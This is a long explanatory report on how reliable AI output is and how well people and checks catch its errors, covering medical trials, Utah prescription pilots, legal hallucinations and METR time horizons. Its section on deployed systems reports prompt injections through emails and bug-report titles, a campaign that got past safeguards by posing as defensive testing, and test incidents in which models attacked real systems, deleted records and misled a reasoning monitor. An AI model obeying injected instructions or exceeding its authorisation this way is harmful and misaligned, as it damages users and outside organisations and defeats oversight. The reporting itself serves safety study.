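The checked proof also meant that mathematicians could be sure the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's explanation for human readers was still a draft of 265 pages, and its argument for the central inequality depended on thirteen assumptions that it didn't prove.

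### A million steps without a mistake

Few tasks have an exact checker, but voting can come close to one if the steps are small enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for twenty disks. On their own, the leading models of 2025 usually managed five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, and failed almost completely with more disks.

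MAKER gives each move to a new agent, which sees only what it needs for that move. This keeps earlier text from confusing it. The system discards badly formatted answers, because an agent that gets the format wrong is more likely to have reasoned badly too. It then collects answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the right move wins with probability

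$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, an agent without voting would typically make a mistake within about the first hundred moves. At that error rate, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. Raising the lead from three to four takes only about a third more computation. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without a mistake, and Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough.

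The method works only under conditions that rarely occur together. Someone has to divide the task into steps in advance, and how to automate this well is an open question. Each step has to be small enough that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a wrong answer is more likely, adding votes makes it more likely to win, as with the hard questions at the start of this section. MAKER also counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, which works for a move in a puzzle but not for a paragraph.

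Some office work comes fairly close, such as applying the same tax rule to a million records. A research project usually doesn't, because its later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. MAKER could carry out every step of an experiment perfectly without detecting that it was the wrong experiment to run.

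## Trials of human review

Where there is no exact checker like Lean, a person usually does the last check. Most of the trials below come from medicine, where researchers can give some doctors good advice and others bad advice and compare their answers. AI usually improves the doctors' answers, but they also accept many of its mistakes and often do no better than the AI alone.

### Why people stop checking

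Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to people's limited attention, which makes them especially likely to skip a check when they have a lot else to think about.

As a model improves, each check is also less likely to find an error. The people who checked citations for Fan and colleagues needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, a reviewer finds an error about every 100 minutes if one claim in 20 is wrong, but only about every 83 hours, or two working weeks, if one in 1,000 is wrong. Few people could stay attentive through that many correct claims. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues warn in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) that a more accurate model can therefore make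 the remaining errors harder to catch.

A better model may still be safer overall, even if its reviewer becomes less alert. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, while the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 80% to 20%. The share of outputs with an uncaught error then falls from 1% to 0.08%. But someone who assumed the reviewer would stay as alert would have predicted 0.02%, a quarter of the actual rate.

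### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

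That average includes three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of them. The effect was probably larger for doctors who read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors with faulty advice would have done better on their own.

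*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did even worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

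These experiments used far more planted errors than a hospital would tolerate in a product. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the errors were the model's own. The model was wrong in 120 (2.3%) of 5,264 readings by pathologists. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

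The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 mistakes, because they may have got some of those cases wrong anyway. A real model may err mostly on slides that people also find hard. Its mistakes would then turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but reviewers would also be least able to correct the model on the slides where it errs most.

Reviewers also do worse when an output is hard to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its outputs are harder to check, and that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong outputs. This suggests that human review will work less well for long research reports, which are much harder to verify than a diagnosis.

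### Whether the reviewer improves on the model

Like a model reviewing its own work, a person may spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. The more accurate the model, the smaller the share of right answers the reviewer can spoil before review lowers overall accuracy. If the reviewer corrects half of the model's errors, that share is 5.6% for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.5% for one that is right 99% of the time.

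In several trials, doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six cases each and let half of them use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage did not carry over to the doctors who used it.

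*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the clinician's and pointed out where they disagreed. Of the 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own opinion first scored 75%, then 82% after consulting the AI and revising it. The AI alone scored highest, at 87% in one part of the paper and 90% in another, but its lead over the clinicians was not statistically significant.

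Wu and colleagues ran a larger trial with a newer model, GPT-5.4, in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that a general doctor would refer to a specialist. Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, though they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. On average they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model, and they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model alone. The physicians evidently knew things that were missing from the model's answers, so a person and a model can in principle do better together than either does alone.

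The same study suggests that reviewers should worry about what an answer leaves out. Omissions, such as a test that the AI should have recommended, made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the AI systems. A doctor who only checks each recommendation won't catch these, because every recommendation may be correct. To notice what is missing, the doctor has to work out what a complete plan would contain, which is much of the work of writing the plan.

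### Helping people review better

One way to help reviewers is to show them the AI's sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its citations, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from reconsidering the question, since no group did so without AI.

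Whether the doctors changed their minds depended heavily on the sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It makes sense to trust a supported answer more, because on the questions that three doctors rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors gave up their correct one. This result rests on only 23 decisions, so the true share who keep their correct answer could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't control which wrong answers came with a convincing source,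 and those questions may have been harder.

The finding matters because search, while making errors rarer, may make the remaining ones more persuasive. In Fan and colleagues' tests, most of the errors that remained on research questions with search cited a real paper that didn't support the claim, and some of those papers may appear to support it.

Explanations have helped less. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, which lowered their accuracy to 61.7%. Adding visual explanations raised it to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

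A system can also flag the passages most likely to be wrong. If the flagged tenth of a report contained 70% of its errors, a reviewer could catch up to 70% of them by reading only that tenth. The benefit depends on how accurately the system flags errors, and Wu and colleagues write that current models can't reliably signal uncertainty. Semantic entropy, for example, would not flag a misconception that the model repeats consistently, and the reviewer might then read that passage less carefully.

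Requiring people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer should make them defer to it less. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Yet in Everett and colleagues' trial, the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did at least as well overall and scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, probably because the AI was usually right and deferring to it helped. An independent judgement is more valuable when the model is weaker or when its rare mistakes do serious harm.

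Having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't fully protect them from its errors. All the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, yet they abandoned the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. Clinicians can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the clinician's opinion, but the transcripts suggest that this opinion sometimes influenced its analysis. An AI's second opinion is more useful if the system withholds the clinician's opinion from the model.

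### Staged review in Utah

Checking a sample saves the most time, but the company has to know when full review can safely stop. For example, in a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments to adults, choosing only from pre-approved topical options.

Under the plan described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. In the third, a physician checks a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, gives a somewhat different schedule, with two physicians approving each early prescription and a monthly sample of 10% at the end.

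Suppose the reviewers find no errors in the first n cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1−p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest error rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no errors in 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. With 500 cases, that limit falls to about 0.6%. At 0.6%, a service with 100,000 patients would make 600 errors. That may be tolerable for acne creams. For a drug where one error in 10,000 prescriptions would be too many, reviewers would need about 30,000 cases without an error to rule out that rate.

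Even these limits assume that the reviewer catches every error. If automation bias makes the reviewer miss half of them, finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500.

The final stage is weaker at finding rare errors. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of which contains a serious error. A 10% sample has about a one in ten chance of including it, so on average ten patients would receive a wrong prescription before a reviewer saw one. That would take about ten months, and the pilot lasts only a year. According to the company's blog post about the pilot, a physician will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, which should reveal some errors that the sample misses, but not treatments that fail without causing either.

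To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also prevents the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

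Agreement with a doctor is also an imperfect measure of safety. In another Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which raised the share of all cases approved by at least one physician to 97%. This second review could only raise the figure, because it excluded the 91% already approved, some of which the second physician might have disputed.

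The American College of Physicians objects that such agreement rates don't by themselves show that a system is safe to work alone. It points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If the AI never asks the right question, the reviewing physician may agree with its decision because neither of them has the relevant fact.

Reviewing ordinary patients' requests also provides little evidence about attackers. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports no serious safety incidents in about the first three months, but it also says that outside red-teamers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use.

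Other pilots must provide more evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the company Legion to have physicians review 250 requests in advance, with more than 98% agreement, and another 1,000 afterwards, with more than 99% agreement. Finding no errors in 1,000 cases would rule out error rates above about 0.3%.

### How long checking takes

Review pays only if it takes less time than doing the work. If a task takes T minutes to do, checking the AI's version takes R minutes, and a person has to redo a share f of the outputs from scratch, the AI saves time when

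$$R+fT<T$$

For a one-hour task where a fifth of the outputs need redoing, checking has to take less than 48 minutes.

The measured time savings in medicine are small. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, doctors with a language model took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for doctors without it, a difference of 8% that was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In both trials, doctors used the model while working through a case. Approving a finished answer might be quicker, but a quick approval is also more likely to miss an error.

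Asking for an independent judgement first takes extra time. Everett and colleagues' clinicians averaged 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI's opinion first and 688 when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions raises the second figure to 723 seconds, and the difference, now about a minute and a half per case (15%), becomes statistically significant.

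Checking sources is slower. At Fan and colleagues' rate of five minutes per claim, verifying a report with 20 claims takes 100 minutes. That is worthwhile if the report would have taken two days to write, but not if an expert could have written it in an hour.

Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes an economic model by Christian Catalini and colleagues in which AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge. The shortage of people who can check the work limits how much of it is useful. Catalini also worries about where future reviewers will come from, since people learn to judge work partly by doing the junior jobs that AI is taking over.

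### From an hour's trial to a year's work

Many of these trials lasted about an hour, and the participants knew researchers would grade their answers. The Pakistani doctors had just over twelve minutes per case and had recently taken a course on AI's mistakes. A doctor at the end of a long shift may be less careful. An editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, warned that the usual time pressure on clinicians would probably make automation bias worse.

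In practice, doctors also have some advantages that the trials left out. They can examine the patient, order another test, and learn over several months which mistakes a particular tool tends to make. An hour with six written cases can't measure that learning or the effects of boredom.

Some evidence from patient care is discouraging. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

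A hospital could measure its reviewers' vigilance by occasionally planting a known error in their ordinary work, with a second check to stop the error from reaching a patient. The testing would have to continue for months, because trust can build quickly. Dratsch and colleagues built it with only ten correct suggestions, and a doctor who has used a good tool for a year may have seen thousands.

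## What has happened in deployed systems

Companies have used AI systems for years, whereas most trials last an hour, and some of the systems' failures are on record. But a failure reaches the record only if someone notices it and has a reason to publish it, and hardly anyone counts the occasions when nothing went wrong. The records are therefore better evidence of which failures can happen than of how often they happen.

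### Road signs

In the 2010s, doctored road signs were a standard example of how attackers might use adversarial images. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light. Such attacks have largely stayed in the laboratory, according to a Nature feature (2024). This is only weak evidence of safety, because a crash caused by stickers could pass for an ordinary accident unless an investigator examined the sign. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many signs people have tampered with.

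One likely reason for the lack of attacks is that they are fragile. The Next Web (2021) noted that an attack can fail when the angle or the lighting changes, and both change as a car approaches a sign.

A car can also use more than one image, along with a map that marks the junction and other sensors that detect crossing traffic, if it has them. Combining video frames can help too, depending on how the car does it. The stickers that fooled a classifier in 84.8% of video frames would also have defeated a majority vote over those frames. If the car instead stopped whenever the classifier recognized a stop sign in at least one of 30 frames, it would miss the sign less than 1% of the time, assuming the frames were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real protection would be weaker. This rule would also make the car stop for signs that weren't there.

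Attackers also have easier options. Someone who wants to cause a crash can remove the stop sign, which works against human drivers too and takes no knowledge of neural networks.

None of these reasons requires a classifier that resists attack, so a differently designed system could lack the protection. Communications of the ACM reports that Robey and colleagues studied robots and self-driving cars controlled by language models and found it easy to mount attacks that could send a car through a red light. Robey said that the complete system was much more vulnerable than the language model alone, particularly when the system took both images and text.

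### Misuse that developers detect

Language models have a longer record of real attacks, much of it published by the companies that sell them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking steps and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and spent about ten days banning accounts as it found them.

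Hallucination hindered the attackers. Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A model that hallucinates less would therefore also be more useful to attackers, unless its safeguards improved too.

These reports cover only what a company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic calls its safeguards "generally effective", but a report on one campaign can't establish that, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Counts of banned accounts have the same problem. If a company bans 1,000 accounts one year and 2,000 the next, it may have faced more attackers, detected a larger share of them, or banned the same people repeatedly.

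Models with downloadable weights leave no such record, because users can run them on their own computers without filters, and no provider logs their requests or can close their accounts. If hosted services become better at catching attackers, some attackers will presumably switch to downloaded models. The companies' reports would then show less misuse even if the total hadn't changed.

The espionage group chose a service that could detect and ban it, possibly because the service's model was enough better than downloadable ones to be worth the risk. That advantage will shrink if downloadable models catch up, and a developer can't add a filter to copies that people already have.

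### Prompt injection in real products

Some of the best-documented injections are demonstrations by researchers. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

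The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI model to sort bug reports that anyone could submit. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in the title of a report could start an attack that exposed the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Days later, somebody used a stolen key to publish a tampered version, which people downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. It installed another AI agent on their computers. That did little apparent damage, but the attacker could have installed something more harmful.

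Researchers can build their reputations by publishing such flaws. Victims have less reason to disclose attacks, and some may never learn of them, because an agent that leaks a file leaves the original in place. Nobody outside the providers knows how many malicious emails and web pages agents have read, so outsiders can't use these incidents to calculate how often attacks succeed.

### Tests that reached the real internet

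In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack. The test environment came from an outside company, Irregular, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public service.

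There were four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
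- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour. By September, after further experiments, it had revised that view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points during its attack and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive and attacked much less often when it saw clues that it lacked authorisation.

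The test environments had failed as well as the models. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. But isolation isn't always possible, because many useful agents need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

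Anthropic also checked whether its other safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. The cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. A monitor that relies on a model's own account can therefore repeat the model's mistakes.

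The incidents also took a long time to find. The one involving Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after an earlier search of 141,006 test runs had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity.

That first search found break-ins in six runs, or about one in 23,500. Few deployment records allow even that calculation, but the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, and all the break-ins came from tests in which a model had its safeguards off and was told to carry out a cyberattack.

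### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best-known public record of hallucination. Opposing lawyers and judges may check the sources cited in a legal brief, and judges often publish what they find. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database of decisions involving hallucinations in April 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that it grew from 149 cases in June of that year to 690 in mid-December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

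The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The fourth quarter had only 117 cases by late November.

Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions come to light. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin must have found many of the other 254 later. Finding another 86 decisions from the third quarter would bring its total level with the first quarter's.

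The database also has a narrow scope. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits fakes that nobody noticed and accusations that the court didn't take up. Coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

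Most of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). They often use AI because they can't get a lawyer, and they are less likely to have a colleague to check the result.

### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases depends on people and courts as well as models. A simple version is

$$\text{recorded cases}=F\,h\,m\,d$$

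Here F is the number of filings written with AI, h is the share of drafts that contain a hallucination, m is the share of those that the filer fails to correct, and d is the share of those uncorrected drafts that a court notices and records.

Suppose people write 100,000 filings with AI, 10% of the drafts contain a hallucination, filers miss 20% of these, and courts record a quarter of the ones they miss. The database gains 500 cases. If AI use then triples while the models' error rate halves, the database gains 750 cases, even though the models have improved. The count could also fall without any improvement in the models, if judges stopped writing about fake citations or the errors became harder to spot.

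Tests of the models themselves don't show a steady improvement either. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that early versions of GPT-4o hallucinated much less in legal citations than GPT-3.5, but that the later GPT-5.1 hallucinated more than those versions, at a rate of 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less familiar ones that can take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, so its result doesn't refute Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026.

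Princeton CITP also notes that 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025. Charlotin's total is about 0.4% of that number, but the percentage means little because his database covers many countries and several years, one lawsuit can involve dozens of filings, and nobody knows how many of those used AI. Charlotin thinks there aren't many hallucination cases, "all things considered". That may be true of the ones courts catch, but his data can't show how many they miss.

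Scientific papers are a better source for estimating a rate, because researchers can check every reference in a sample, whether or not anybody has complained. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) highlights a large-scale study of citations to work that doesn't exist. Such a study would miss citations to real papers that don't support the claim, which Fan and colleagues found to be common.

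### Errors that passed several reviewers

In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government, as Willison notes on his weblog. The report cited academic work that didn't exist, and Deloitte admitted it had used generative AI. Neither the firm nor the department that published the report had caught the problem. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted it after publication.

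People don't always check their work better after a warning. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had to correct a brief that cited fake cases. Masnick reported in June 2026 that the corrected brief contained more fake cases.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, yet he filed a document with invented quotations attributed to real cases. When told that the quotations didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the courts had decided. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

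People may also use AI without opening a chatbot. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an invented case. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A rule that covered only chatbots might not have prevented the error.

### Too many findings for people to check

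Human checking can also limit how much useful work AI produces, as a large search for software flaws shows. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find security flaws with its models. Some of the reported flaws aren't real, so people usually have to reproduce a finding before anyone spends time on a repair. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers:

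| Stage, by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The stages don't form a strict sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 findings in six months, or about 1,000 a month. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than two and a half years. The list grew by nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, about six times as fast as people had reviewed them.

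Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is more critical. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since September.

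The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. In September it listed 202, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 flaws in the next two months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also finds that Anthropic's figures don't support part of VulnCheck's criticism, and adds that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products.

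Even so, Anthropic's own figures show a growing backlog of unpatched flaws. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws, 97 of them patched. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans and sort through the findings themselves, which shifts work from its own reviewers to the maintainers. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. It rejected 19 and classed the other six as low-severity flaws.

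Outside firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. One project is a small sample, and the firms' figure includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that a maintainer won't fix. Still, the firms' rate is a poor guide to how much of a maintainer's time the unreviewed reports will waste.

### Who pays for a miss

A failure often harms someone other than the person using the model, and providers differ in how much they can do about it afterwards.

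| Failure | Who bears the cost | When somebody notices | What the provider can correct for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | Mostly outsiders, such as hacked organisations | When monitoring detects it or a victim investigates | The filters and the accounts |
| Misuse of a downloaded model | Mostly outsiders | When a victim investigates | Nothing on copies people already have |
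| Prompt injection | The user, their employer or their customers | At once if files disappear, perhaps never if data leaks | Its own service, but not every product built on the model |
| Hallucination | The user and anyone who relies on the answer | When somebody checks the source | The model and its search tools, but not documents already in use |

An attacker wants the harm to happen and has no reason to report it, whereas a lawyer who cites a fake case is usually harmed by it too and so has a reason to check. Charlotin told AFP that such a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", although some still win because their underlying argument was right. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also quotes New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. The fake opinions may also damage the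 reputations of the judges named as their authors.

A provider can give every customer a model that hallucinates less, but it can't correct the errors in briefs already filed in court or reports published on government websites. Somebody has to find each error and persuade the author to fix it.

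## Reliability on long tasks and in AI research

Many forecasts of transformative AI assume that agents will soon carry out research projects by themselves, which may take months, compared with the few days a lawyer might need to write a brief. The closest evidence on whether they can comes from tests of complete systems, in which a model can search the web, run code and check its own work.

### How METR measures long work

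The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. They worked out how long each task takes a person, by timing people or by estimate, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

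$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the task's length in human working time, h is the 50% time horizon (the length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h multiplied by 4<sup>−1/β</sup>. Both horizons measure how long a person would need to do the task, not how long the agent runs.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdko noted. Someone who could tolerate one failure in five therefore had to use it only for tasks shorter than half an hour. This gap was typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

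Both horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months over the several years they studied. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months. At that pace, horizons would double four times between GPT-5 and December 2026, bringing the 50% horizon to about 37 hours and the 80% horizon to just under 7 hours. This is an extrapolation, and the measurements themselves have become less reliable as the best models become too capable for the tasks. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended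 tasks.

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to be confident even about the 95% horizon. To show that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of a given length, it would have to complete about 300 different tasks of that length without failing. METR's later collection had 228 tasks of all lengths.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple model that gives an estimate for 99%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of human working time, however much of the task it has already done. If that rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

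$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the agent succeeds half the time at length T, then e<sup>−λT</sup> = ½, so λ = ln 2 / T. Substituting this into the formula and solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

$$t_p = T\,\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\ln 2}$$

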